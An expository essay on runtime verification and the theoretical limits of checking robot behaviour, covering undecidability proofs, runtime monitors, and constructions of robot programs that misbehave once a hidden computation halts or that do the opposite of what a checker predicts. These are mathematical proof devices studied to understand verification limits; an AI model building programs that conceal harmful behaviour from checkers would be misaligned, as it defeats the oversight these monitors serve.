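# Checking non-trivial properties of robot behaviour at runtime

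## What it means to check a robot while it runs

Runtime verification checks a system's behaviour against a stated requirement while the system is running. For robots, the requirement might be that a driverless car obeys traffic law, or that a machine carrying goods through a crowd does not hurt anyone. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) describe an autonomous robotic system as a machine that uses artificial intelligence and has a physical presence, and they argue that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that such a machine is correct. Researchers disagree about what else could. In 2021 and 2022, Jan van Leeuwen of Utrecht University and Jiří Wiedermann of the Czech Academy of Sciences proved that no checker can judge every robot in their models correctly. Researchers in runtime verification nevertheless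 build checkers, some of which run on robots. Both groups can be right, because they often mean different things by checking.

### A robot as a repeating program

Theorists commonly treat a robot as a program that repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (2021) describes a program that initializes itself and then repeats this cycle for as long as the robot is on. When sensing, the program updates its variables with new sensor data, including a description of the situation around the robot. When planning, it combines that description with stored data, computes the actions it could take and selects among them. When acting, it carries out the selection, for instance by turning the wheels or sending a message.

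A hospital robot, for example, might carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. Halfway down a corridor, it comes upon a parked bed with visitors standing around it. It has room to pass on the left or right, and it can also stop, all of which are acceptable. It is also heavy enough to keep going straight and push the visitors aside, which is unacceptable. The robot completes 10 cycles a second, so its program has 100 milliseconds to read the sensors and choose a motor command before the next cycle begins.

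Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, write each cycle as a pair (s, b), where s is the situation on the robot's input ports and b is the behaviour it outputs in response. A run is the sequence of these pairs, (s₀, b₀)(s₁, b₁)(s₂, b₂)…, and may be infinite. The delivery robot adds 36,000 pairs to its run every hour. Their model sets a fixed limit on the number of instructions per cycle, so the next output always arrives in time.

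Each new situation depends on the surroundings as well as on what the robot has already done, so a single program has a great many possible runs. One run follows if the visitors step aside, and another if a nurse wheels the bed forward. Even if the sensors could report only four different situations per cycle, one minute of work (600 cycles) would allow 4⁶⁰⁰ input sequences, a number with 362 digits. Most of those sequences would never occur in a real corridor, but nobody could test all the rest.

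### Properties, and how an action can violate one

Here, a property is the set of acceptable runs. "Never pushes a person" is the set of runs in which the robot never drives into anyone. A robot satisfies the property if every run it can produce is in the set. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen write this as L_R ⊆ L_P, where L_R is the set of runs that robot R can generate and L_P is the set of runs that property P allows. So a delivery robot that has not touched anyone in three years still fails to satisfy the property if some sequence of situations it has never met would make it drive into a visitor.

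Checking a property at runtime is useful only if some of the actions open to the robot satisfy the property and others violate it. It is not enough that several different actions satisfy it, as passing left, passing right and stopping do in the corridor. If the engineers fit a bumper that cuts the power before any contact, the robot can no longer push. It still has three options, but they all satisfy the property, so a checker would approve whichever one it takes. If the original robot is instead in a narrower corridor, where it can only stop or push, only stopping is acceptable, and a checker has to distinguish it from pushing.

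Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann have the second idea in mind. They describe a robot that can go forward, pass left or right, turn a corner or stop, each with its own consequences. They call a property of robot interactions hard to verify when some of the meaningful actions satisfy it and some do not. Their usual word for such properties is "non-trivial", which their theorems define in more than one way. Whether left is better than right is a separate question for the planner and has no bearing on whether the robot has broken a rule.

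### Three different questions

Asking whether the delivery robot behaves acceptably could mean asking about its next action, its run so far, or every run it could produce.

An action can be harmless in the current situation and still break a rule. For example, a hospital may require a robot that has stopped for people to stay still until the way has been clear for two full seconds. If the sensors now show an empty corridor, the planner's proposal to drive forward is harmless. Whether it follows the rule depends on the previous 20 cycles, so a checker has to store them.

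The third question differs from the first two because it is about situations that have not arisen and may never arise. One bad run shows that the answer is no, but a good run, however long, cannot show that it is yes, because the robot may push someone in another run. If a proof shows that every possible run is acceptable, then the current run is acceptable too and needs no monitoring, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

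In their 2021 report, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann mainly study a question of this third kind, which is whether an observer who inspects a robot's program and monitors its behaviour can tell that the robot will *always* obey a given set of rules. They also consider single actions of one robot towards another, but there too the checker must decide for any pair of robots, from their programs and data.

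### Verifying a program and monitoring a run

Program verification means trying to answer the third question, whether all of a program's possible runs satisfy the property, from the program itself. The best-developed technique is model checking, in which software explores a mathematical model of the system before the system runs. Leucker's teaching slides (2023) write the model-checking problem as L(S) ⊆ L(φ), where S is the system and φ the specification. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen use the same containment to define when a robot satisfies a property. They also note that an algorithm can decide it when finite-state automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, describe both the robot's runs and the acceptable ones. Difficulties arise when a robot's program can do more than a finite-state machine can.

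Leucker (2013) defines a runtime monitor as a device that reads a finite trace, the part of a run produced so far, and gives a verdict. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) describes a version with three verdicts: true, false and "?", which means that the run so far does not settle whether the property holds.

Consider how this works in the corridor. A monitor for "never pushes a person" starts at "?". If the robot drives into a visitor, the verdict changes to false and stays there, since nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the push. If the robot behaves well, the verdict remains "?" for as long as a push is still possible, which may be for ever. A monitor for "delivers the medicines to ward 4 at some point" works the other way round: it can reach true, on delivery, but while the robot might still arrive it cannot reach false. (Theorists call the first a safety property and the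 second a co-safety property.)

A monitor can give more definite verdicts if its designers build in knowledge of the system. Bollig gives the example of a system that will emit exactly one of two signals, either an error or a signal after which no error can occur. A monitor that knows this can return true for "no error ever occurs" as soon as the second signal appears, even though the run never ends. Without that knowledge, it would have to keep returning "?". Building such a monitor requires analysis beforehand, so monitoring and program verification are less separate in practice than one would expect from their definitions. But a monitor can also work on a system that nobody has a model of, as long as the system's behaviour is visible.

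Leucker adds that how efficiently a monitor runs matters more than how efficiently it is generated. Engineers can let a computer work overnight to construct a monitor for the delivery robot, but the finished monitor has to process each new pair in about 100 milliseconds to keep up.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Two classical results give reason to expect program verification to fail in general. The older is that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Strachey (1965) published a proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, having forgotten the details of one that Alan Turing had explained to him in 1953.

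Suppose a test T returned True for every program that terminates and False for every program that does not. We could then write a program P that starts by applying T to P itself. If T returns True, P goes back to its first line and repeats this forever. If T returns False, P stops. T is wrong about P in both cases, so no such test can exist.

The argument shows that no test is correct for *all* programs, but a test might still be correct for nearly all the programs that people write. The problem is also asymmetric in a way that carries over to robots. We learn that a program terminates if we run it and see it stop, but we learn very little if it is still running after a week.

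Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the impossibility result for halting to properties of the sets of whole numbers that a program can list one after another. He proved that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, such as containing the number 7, no general method can decide from a program whether the set it lists has that property. The more familiar modern version is about functions. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) states that no non-trivial property of *partial* computable functions is decidable from a program that computes the function. Partial means that the program may run for ever on some inputs without giving an answer. Non-trivial, in Rice's sense, means that some of the functions have the property and some do not.

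Rice's theorem applies to what a program computes, not to facts about the program itself. For example, we can find out whether a program stops within five steps by running it for five steps. Rice also remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions.

### Why Rice's theorem does not apply directly to robots

Keeping to traffic law is a property that some robots have and others do not. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude, roughly, that no method can decide such a property from a robot's program. This resembles Rice's theorem, but they insist that it does not follow from the theorem, because robot programs keep receiving input, may never terminate, and always respond within bounded time. Two robot programs also cannot usually be joined to make a third.

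The bounded response time is the biggest obstacle to applying the usual undecidability proof to robots. That proof takes an arbitrary program M and builds a new program that runs M to the end and only then computes something with the property in question. If M never stops, the new program never computes anything, so deciding whether it has the property would amount to deciding whether M halts. A robot program cannot wait indefinitely for M to finish. The delivery robot must send its motors a command within 100 milliseconds, and in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model, a cycle that overruns its limit produces an idle output before the next cycle begins.

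Rice's theorem, copied word for word, is false for such robots. Take the property that the robot's first command after start-up is to stand still, which some robots have and others lack. Anyone with the program can decide whether a robot has this property by running one cycle for each possible first reading and checking the output, because the input ports carry only finitely many signals. One should therefore be wary of *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a preprint with a lemma that applies Rice's theorem directly to interactive agents. The lemma treats an agent's behaviour as a partial computable function that returns a history of the interaction if the interaction halts and nothing otherwise. Robots that always respond may well fit that description, but Rice's theorem is about the class of *all* partial computable functions, and a property that is undecidable over the whole class can be decidable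 over part of it.

*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* cites a result from the 1950s and 1960s that, for functions that return a value on every input, the properties one can decide from the program are the same as those one can decide by querying the function's values. This makes the question about the first command decidable, but not questions about everything a program will ever output. Rice showed that his result about listed sets still holds when every function involved always returns a value, so whether 7 ever appears on the list remains undecidable. "Never pushes a person" is much more like the question about 7 than the question about the first command, since no finite number of well-behaved cycles can establish it. There is therefore good reason to suspect that something like Rice's theorem holds for robots, but it needs its own proof that takes the cycle into account.

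Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann argue from theorems they prove that no general checker exists for the properties those theorems cover. Bollig and Leucker represent a second position, that a monitor can often determine whether a robot's actual run has a property even when nobody can determine from the program whether all its runs do. A third approach is to change the robot rather than the checker, either by allowing only programs simple enough to verify or by placing a supervising component between the planner and the motors.

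## The case that no procedure can certify every robot from its program

A robot cannot stop work to wait for a computation to finish, so the usual undecidability proof fails for robots. In their 2021 report, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann avoid this problem by having the robot carry out a small piece of an unrelated computation in every cycle, alongside its ordinary work. If the computation ever ends, the robot starts to misbehave. Anyone who could tell from the program whether the robot always behaves could therefore also tell whether the computation ends, and no general method can do that.

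### A robot that changes when a computation halts

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove that no algorithm can decide for every robot whether its actions always satisfy a property P, if robots may use unlimited memory and P is non-trivial by their 2021 definition. Roughly, that definition requires a program ρ that always satisfies P, and replacement actions that an engineer could swap in at the start of any cycle so that the robot keeps running but sometimes violates P. For the delivery robot, ρ might be a program that stops for people, and the replacement for "stop" might be "keep going straight". The robot would sense and plan as before.

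Now take any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a finite program and an endless tape for memory. We build a new robot program from ρ and this machine:

1. At start-up, set a flag to true and store the machine's starting configuration (its internal state, its tape and its position on the tape).
2. In every cycle, sense and plan as ρ does.
3. While the flag is true, act as ρ does, and then advance the stored machine by 100 steps. If it halts during those steps, set the flag to false.
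4. Once the flag is false, carry out the replacement actions instead.

The number 100 is arbitrary. It only has to be fixed, so that every cycle finishes on time.

If the machine never halts, the flag stays true and the robot behaves exactly like ρ, so it satisfies P. If the machine halts, the robot switches to the replacement actions and does not satisfy P. Since we can carry out this construction mechanically for any Turing machine, an algorithm that judged every robot correctly would solve the halting problem.

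The argument is the same whether P is traffic law or hospital rules, except that P determines which actions go into steps 3 and 4. Requiring programs to keep their calculations separate from their actions would not help, because both the program the proof starts from and the one it constructs already do so.

### What a test and an inspection would find

Suppose the machine inside the delivery robot halts after 1,000,000 steps. At 100 steps per cycle and 10 cycles per second, the flag changes at the end of cycle 10,000, which is 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes, after start-up. From cycle 10,001 on, the robot will push any visitor it meets. An inspector who watches for the first ten minutes sees 6,000 faultless cycles, because the robot has so far done exactly what ρ would have done.

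An inspector who also has the program can do better. She can copy the Turing machine out of it and run it on a fast computer, which will complete a million steps in well under a second, but she has to decide when to stop. If the machine is still running after a trillion steps, she knows that the robot will satisfy P for its first 10 billion cycles, or about 32 years of continuous work. That would be enough for any hospital, but it does not establish whether the robot *always* satisfies P, which is the question in the theorem.

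For some machines, nobody knows whether the property holds. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they have not proved the conjecture. If the delivery robot ran the same search and pushed a person on finding such a number, it would satisfy "never pushes a person" only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran the safe-opening program for up to a million steps and saw nothing wrong. The same test found a violation at step 1,001 in a program built on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million.

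### The analogue of Rice's theorem

The 2021 proof takes a program apart and puts it back together with two sets of actions. In their 2022 paper, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen want to assume less, because parts from different makes of robot may not fit together. They need only one robot that satisfies P and one that does not, which is what non-trivial means in that paper. But they also need P to be regular, which roughly means that a violation must remain a violation if certain finite periods come before it.

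The proof uses idle robots. An idle robot gives the output "nil" in every cycle, so it never does anything that an onlooker could see, but it can still calculate internally. All idle robots behave alike, so either they all satisfy P or none of them does. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen allow two ways of combining an idle robot with a working one:

- **Postponing.** The combined robot idles while it simulates a Turing machine, a fixed number of steps per cycle. If the machine halts, the robot starts up as the working robot.
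- **Pre-empting.** The combined robot does the working robot's job while it simulates the machine. If the machine halts, the robot stops work and idles for ever.

Suppose first that idling satisfies P, as it does for "never pushes a person". Take a robot N that violates P and postpone it until the machine halts. If the machine never halts, the combined robot idles forever and satisfies P. If the machine halts, N starts, and at least one of N's possible runs violates P. Because P is regular, idling first does not remove the violation. So the combined robot satisfies P if and only if the machine never halts.

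Suppose instead that idling violates P, as it does for "keeps returning to ward 4, for ever". Take a robot M that satisfies P and pre-empt it. If the machine never halts, the combined robot makes its rounds like M and satisfies P. If the machine halts, the robot ends up idling and violates P despite its earlier rounds, again because P is regular. (If the property required only a single delivery, an earlier delivery would satisfy it even if the robot later idled. That property is not regular, so the theorem does not cover it.) Here too, the combined robot satisfies P if and only if the machine does not halt.

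The argument depends on the simulated machine taking no input from the robot's sensors. This means that if the machine halts, it halts in every run, whatever happens in the corridor. If it did take sensor input, the checker would have to decide a different question for each run.

If P is regular and non-trivial, an algorithm that could decide which robots satisfy P would therefore solve the halting problem. Conversely, if P is trivial, either every robot satisfies it or none does, so an algorithm can print the same answer every time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that, for regular P, the set of programs that satisfy P is decidable if and only if P is trivial.

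No procedure can even list all and only the programs that satisfy such a property. Suppose one could. Given a Turing machine, we could build the combined robot, then run the machine while watching for the robot's program on the list. Eventually either the machine would halt or the program would appear, which would again solve the halting problem.

The postponing argument assumes that, after the wait, the surroundings still allow N any run it could have had by starting at once. In a real corridor, the visitors may have gone home by then. This matters little for a rule about pushing people, since more visitors will come, but it could matter for a fault that appears only in circumstances that never recur.

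### A guard who must decide whether to release an engineer

In these proofs, someone inspects a robot. In an earlier paper, *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (2014), Englert, Siebert and Ziegler made the robot the inspector and asked whether it could always do the right thing.

The scenario is the last in a series of variations on the trolley problem, in which someone at a railway switch must choose who gets hurt. In the earlier variations, either both choices are bad or the agent lacks information it needs. In the last one, a saboteur who claims to have reformed has written the control software for a railway switch. She delivers it in person, with the source code. A guard robot must detain her until it has checked whether any sequence of inputs would make the software send a train onto a track that is closed because people are working there. The robot must keep her in custody if such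 a sequence exists, and must eventually release her if it doesn't. One choice is right, and the robot has all the code that determines which. Yet no algorithm makes the right choice for every program she might have written.

Englert and colleagues prove that the guard's question remains undecidable even if the engineer truthfully promises that her software always finishes in a time proportional to the length of its input. Take any program B and an input y for it. The engineer can write software that reads n signals, simulates B on y for n steps, and operates the dangerous switch only if B has halted by then. This software keeps the promise, but some input will operate the switch if and only if B halts on y, because B's running time, however long, is the length of some possible input.

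This is very close to the robot that advances a Turing machine by 100 steps per cycle. Each response is quick, and a checker could easily verify any one of them. But the checker would have to consider an unlimited number of responses and inputs of unlimited length.

A guard that tries longer and longer inputs will eventually expose any malicious software. If the software is sound, the search may never end, and an innocent engineer stays locked up. Englert and colleagues deliberately set no deadline, since one would only make the guard's task harder.

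They conclude that a robot cannot always act morally even when a morally right choice exists. This is correct, but only for a robot guard that has to work out for itself whether arbitrary software is sound. Checking a finished proof is routine for a computer, even when finding one is not. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply a computer-checkable proof with their software. An engineer who could provide one would go free, though an engineer with sound software and no proof would still be stuck.

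They also leave open how often such cases arise. Even "most programs" is hard to define, because there are infinitely many programs and the proportion with a given feature can depend on how programs are written down.

### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

A gatekeeper can always confirm that a bad program is bad, but not always that a good one is good. Pérez-Acle studies this imbalance for AI assistants that write small programs and submit them to a gatekeeper, who decides from the code whether each program may run. Being able to confirm a property here means having a procedure that eventually returns yes for every program with that property and never returns yes for any other. The procedure may run forever on programs without the property.

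The answer depends on the kind of requirement:

| Requirement | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm all compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program received | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The gatekeeper can detect a violation of a prohibition by running the program until it performs the forbidden action. But no procedure can confirm compliance for every program, because a program might simulate a Turing machine and perform the forbidden action only if the machine halts.

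To check for leaked secrets, the gatekeeper has to compare two runs. If only one has published a value, the program may be leaking information, or the other run may be slower. For requests, the argument uses two programs built from a Turing machine. The first answers request number n unless the machine halts within n steps, so it complies if and only if the machine never halts. The second answers only after the machine has halted, so it violates the requirement if and only if the machine never halts. A procedure that could confirm either compliance or violation in general could therefore confirm that a machine never halts, which no procedure can do for all machines.

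Pérez-Acle's programs may run forever without answering, whereas a robot gives some output in every cycle, but much the same division applies to robots. A program checker can eventually catch every robot that violates a prohibition, but no checker can do this for duties that continue indefinitely. If any sequence of sensor readings can occur, an inspector can work through all sequences of one reading, then two, then three, and will eventually find one that makes the delivery robot push someone, if one exists. This method fails for "keeps returning to ward 4". A robot might idle while it simulates a Turing machine and start its rounds only if the machine halts. That robot violates the property if and only if the machine never halts, so no procedure can confirm every violation.

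Pérez-Acle also determines which requirements on visible behaviour allow a procedure to confirm every compliant program. A finite record of the program's visible behaviour must be enough to establish compliance, nothing the program does later may undo it, and a computer must be able to list the records that count. "Calls the audit system on the first input" is such a requirement. It follows that, for any requirement that some programs meet and others do not, no procedure can confirm every compliant program if the program that never does anything visible complies, or every violator if it does not. This is because a program that has done nothing visible so far may still act later. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's idle robots are useful in their proof for a similar reason.

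The safe programs that a checker fails to approve may be strange, but they need not be enormous. Given a checker that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for evidence that would make the checker approve the program itself. If it finds any, it performs the forbidden action. Approving this program would therefore be a mistake, so the search never succeeds and the program never performs the forbidden action. The program is safe, but the checker does not approve it. It is about as long as the checker. For four simple checkers, the programs were fewer than 1,000 characters longer than the checkers they were built to defeat.

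Ordinary programs cause far less trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of between 4 and 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while running each for 32 steps missed only 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. These results do not give a failure rate for hospital robots, because random instructions do not represent robot software well and the error counts exclude programs whose safety the experiment could not determine. Still, they are good evidence that a checker can be right about nearly all the programs it checks, even though the theorems prove that it must be wrong about some programs.

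### Real robots have finite memory

The most obvious objection to the 2021 theorem is that it assumes robots have unlimited memory. A robot simulating a Turing machine has to store everything on the machine's tape, which can grow without limit. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann grant that this assumption is too strong in practice, even for robots with many terabytes of memory.

The 2022 theorem has the same weakness. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume either that the robots are as powerful as Turing machines or that they can run the simulation on an outside computer, for instance in the cloud, which reports whether the simulated machine halts. The second option only moves the need for unlimited memory from the robot to the outside computer.

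With finite memory, checking becomes decidable for finite-state properties. A robot with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states. We can draw a map with a point for each state and an arrow for each sensor reading that takes the robot from one state to another. If checking the property requires memory, such as a count of the last 20 cycles, we add that to the states. The robot can push a visitor if and only if some path leads from the starting point to a state in which it does so, and a computer can search the whole map. For "keeps returning to ward 4", the computer looks for a reachable loop that never passes through the ward. The simulated Turing machine no longer poses a special problem, because in a finite memory it must halt, repeat an earlier configuration or run out of space.

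But the map grows very quickly. The following times assume a computer that examines a billion states a second:

| Bits of memory | Possible states | Time to examine them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 6 × 10⁷³ years |

Three hundred bits is less than 38 bytes, and any real robot has far more memory than that. So the objection is right that undecidability is not what stops us from checking a real robot, but an exhaustive search would not help much.

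Counting states can also make a problem look harder than it is. A delivery robot might count down from 2⁴⁰, one per cycle, and push the next visitor it meets after reaching zero. Testing the robot would take about 3,500 years, and searching the map of its states would take 18 minutes, but a programmer reading the code would notice the countdown almost immediately. Good checking software also uses a program's structure instead of visiting its states one by one. Can a checker always find such a shortcut?

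Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that checking even one fixed finite system can be PSPACE-hard if the specification uses a sufficiently expressive logic. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Computer scientists generally believe that some of those problems have no polynomial-time solution (P ≠ PSPACE), though nobody has proved it, so this kind of checking probably has none either. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications have no checking method faster than exponential. That does not follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial time, and some running times lie between polynomial and exponential.

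Pérez-Acle considers the same question for programs with a deadline. If a program may run for at most T steps, a gatekeeper can run it in isolation for T steps and see whether it does anything forbidden. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof constructs a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes well before the deadline, the program has enough time left to make the prediction false.

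Pérez-Acle then sets T to 2ᵐ and concludes that checking machines with m bits of memory can take about 2ᵐ steps. The argument does not quite establish this, because the contrary program needs room to run the checker and may itself need more than m bits. A related result does hold for these machines. A checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory must itself have roughly m bits or more, since otherwise a program could contain the checker and contradict it. So a small safety chip cannot correctly judge every program that the robot's much larger main computer could hold.

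One version of the question remains undecidable even though every robot is finite. Suppose a manufacturer sells the same program on models with different amounts of memory. The program simulates a Turing machine, pushes visitors if the machine halts, and behaves well for ever if the memory runs out first. For each model, a finite search can determine whether the robot is safe. But the program is safe on *every* model, however large its memory, if and only if the machine never halts. Gumbau Mezquita derives the general result from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a sentence of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", is true in all finite structures. Here too, a procedure can find any failure by trying larger and larger structures, but none can confirm every success.

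How much this matters depends on which machines the answer must cover. A hospital that has bought one model needs an answer only for that model. A regulator that wants to approve a program for all future hardware faces the undecidable question, but can avoid it by setting a maximum memory size, which leaves only finitely many sizes. Gumbau Mezquita is mainly concerned with AI systems that rewrite themselves, and argues that they need a guarantee for all finite systems because nobody knows in advance which system they will become. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's robots run fixed programs, so their proofs do not rely on this argument.

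Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann respond to the objection by changing the argument. The main theorem of their 2021 report is about the messages one robot sends to another, and it does not need unlimited memory or a simulated Turing machine.

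## The case that no module can judge every interaction at runtime

In their 2021 report, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove that no device can correctly determine, for every pair of robots in their model, whether the next message from one to the other will be acceptable, if the robots can use the device too. This holds even though the task looks far easier than certifying a robot, which means judging everything it could ever do. An observer at runtime might need to judge only one message, which the robot will compute within a cycle.

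### One robot instructs another

Suppose two delivery robots are in a narrow corridor, one behind the other, and visitors around a bed are blocking the way. The robot in front can stop or push. The robot behind can send it "wait" or "keep going". The hospital forbids robots from telling each other to push a person. Whether the robot behind breaks this rule depends only on the message it sends, so sending "keep going" breaks the rule even if the robot in front stops.

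In the model, robot A *targets* robot B when the two have detected each other and A's program is set to send B an instruction, typically one that disrupts B's work. Every robot has a program, an internal state and a description of the situation around it, and A can access all three for any robot it targets.

The model also has a fixed list of exceptional situations. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest it might include situations that arise in an operating room, in a spacecraft cabin, on the approach to a traffic light or in the trolley problem. In each of them, the robot has both good and bad options. When B is in a listed situation, A's instruction may depend only on B's program, state and situation, and not on A's own battery level, stored data or surroundings. When B is in any other situation, the instruction may depend on everything A has stored. We can put "people blocking a narrow corridor"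 on the hospital's list.

### What the module has to answer

The observer in this model has both robots' programs and online access to all the data in their control units. To judge an instruction, she calls a P-module, which is any hardware or software that determines whether the instruction satisfies property P. For a listed situation, the module needs A's program, B's program, B's internal state q and B's situation Z, so we can write the call as Mod(A, B, q, Z). The inputs do not include the finished instruction, so the module must compute what A will send from A's program.

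The module must return the correct answer, yes or no, in finite time for every pair of robots. It is not allowed to return "don't know".

"Right" means right by the observer's own standards. Two observers may disagree about which instructions are ethical, and each may have her own module. The theorem therefore does not depend on moral disagreement. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann mention Kant's belief that every moral problem has only one correct resolution, and their proof would still work if he was right. In the corridor, everyone may agree that "wait" is acceptable and "keep going" is not, but the difficulty is determining which of the two a robot will send.

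The theorem covers interaction properties that are non-trivial, but it defines the term differently from the halting-based theorems. A property P is non-trivial here if at least one situation on the list has two meaningful instructions, one that always satisfies P and one that always violates it, regardless of which robots send and receive them or what state those robots are in. The hospital's rule qualifies because of "wait" and "keep going". According to van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, legality also qualifies wherever one robot can incite another to an illegal act, since incitement is usually illegal itself.

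### A robot that sends the opposite instruction

Lemma 1 of the 2021 report states that if P is non-trivial for a listed situation Ẑ, no feasible P-module is always right about the instructions that robots send to robots in Ẑ. (Feasible means, roughly, that a robot could use the module itself.)

To prove this, suppose that such a module exists. Take the program of any robot and change only the part that computes instructions to robots in listed situations. Call the new program A. When a robot running A targets some robot B in situation Ẑ, and B's program is no longer than A, it does the following:

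1. Retrieve B's program.
2. Call Mod(B, B, q, Ẑ), where q is B's current state. This asks whether a robot *with B's program* would satisfy P if it were targeting B now.
3. If the answer is yes, send the instruction that violates P.
4. If the answer is no, send the instruction that satisfies P.

In all other cases, the robot does whatever the original program would have done.

This causes no problem with most robots. Suppose B is an ordinary delivery robot that always tells others to wait. The call in step 2 returns yes, so A sends B "keep going". To check whether A's instruction satisfies P, the observer calls Mod(A, B, q, Ẑ). The correct answer is no, and the module can return it.

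Now suppose that the robot in front also runs A. The observer calls Mod(A, A, q, Ẑ). The robot behind makes exactly the same call in step 2, because the B it has met is another A. The module is deterministic, so both calls return the same answer:

| Module's answer: does the instruction satisfy P? | Instruction that A then sends | Does it really satisfy P? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | "Keep going" | No |
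| No | "Wait" | Yes |

Both answers are wrong, so the module we assumed cannot exist.

Theorem 2 of the report extends this to modules for interactions in general. Restricting a general module to cases where one robot targets another in a listed situation would produce a P-module of the kind that Lemma 1 excludes.

The list of exceptional situations ensures that the robot and the observer call the module with the same inputs. If A's instruction could also depend on A's own state and surroundings, the module would need those as inputs too, and the proof would have to ensure that the robot and the observer supplied the same values for them.

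The module fails only if two robots running A can meet in Ẑ. The model allows this because any valid program can run on several robots, and every action open to a robot has some chance of being selected. The theorem holds however rarely they would meet, because the module must be right about every possible meeting.

### The diagonal argument behind the proof

We can see why A asks about B instead of itself by listing the possible programs R1, R2, R3 and so on, and recording whether the instruction satisfies P for each sender and receiver. The entries for R1 to R3 below are invented. We assume that every receiver is in Ẑ and has just started up, so we can ignore differences in internal state.

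| Sender | To R1 | To R2 | To R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| R2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| R3 | no | no | **no** |
| A | no | no | yes |

The bold entries are the cases where a robot targets another robot running the same program. Each entry in A's row is the opposite of the bold entry in the same column, because A looks up that bold entry and sends the receiver the instruction with the opposite status. But A is a valid program, so it also has a column. The entry where A's row meets A's column would have to be the opposite of itself.

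Georg Cantor used the same device to show that no list can contain all the real numbers. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, trace most impossibility proofs of this kind to a combination of Cantor's argument and the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). They count the 2021 report among the proven results and describe it as an extension of Rice's theorem to robot programs. That description fits the report's halting-based theorem well. The theorem about messages has a similar conclusion, but its proof does not use any undecidability result.

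The argument also avoids a step that similar proofs need, in which a program obtains its own code. Pérez-Acle's program, for example, must do this before it can consult a checker about itself, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that it can. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's robot instead gets the code from the robot in front of it.

The obvious way to write a P-module is to have it simulate the sender. To judge A's instruction to another A, the module would simulate A until A called the module. It would then have to simulate that call, which involves simulating A again, and so on without end. A programmer might add a time limit after which the module returns no. A's own call would then also return no, so A would send "wait", and the module would have rejected a harmless message. If the module returned yes at the time limit instead, A would send "keep going", and the module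 would have approved a harmful message.

The theorem treats these two errors equally, but a hospital would not. A module that returns no whenever it is unsure would raise some false alarms and might never approve a bad instruction. Theorem 2 excludes only modules that make no errors of either kind, so such a module is still possible.

### Feasible modules and the limit on program size

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann want this theorem to hold even for robots with limited memory. Their robot calls the module, so the module must not need more memory than the robot has. They call a P-module feasible if every call finishes within time and memory bounds that depend only on the size of its inputs.

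One of those inputs is B's program, which is why A first compares program sizes. A robot may meet others whose programs are of any length, and no fixed amount of memory would be enough for all of them. If A is 50 megabytes long and B's program is two gigabytes, A makes no call and behaves as the original program would have. When A does make a call, the inputs are never much larger than A itself, apart from the data about B's state and situation, so the memory it needs has a limit that depends only on the size of A and those data. When two robots running A meet, their programs are equally long, so the decisive call always goes ahead.

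Read literally, the definition of "feasible" includes every algorithm that always finishes. There are only finitely many inputs of any given length, so such an algorithm has a longest running time for inputs of that length, however long that may be. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann evidently mean something stricter, since they describe feasible modules as ones that work "at robot-scale", within a robot's reasonable memory limits. On that reading, Theorem 2 leaves open whether a module too large or too slow for robots could be right about all of them.

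Pérez-Acle tested eight program checkers against the contrary programs from the proof about deadlines, which do the opposite of what a checker predicts. The deadlines ranged from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program right up to the deadline was always correct, because the program had no time left to act on the answer. The other seven were faster and always wrong. One of them ran the program for only half the allowed time. With a deadline of 1,024 steps, it answered after 513 steps, and the program broke the rule at step 515.

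A slow module could likewise correctly judge a robot that must send its message before the module finishes. But unless the observer's computer is faster than the robot's, she will get the answer too late to stop the message.

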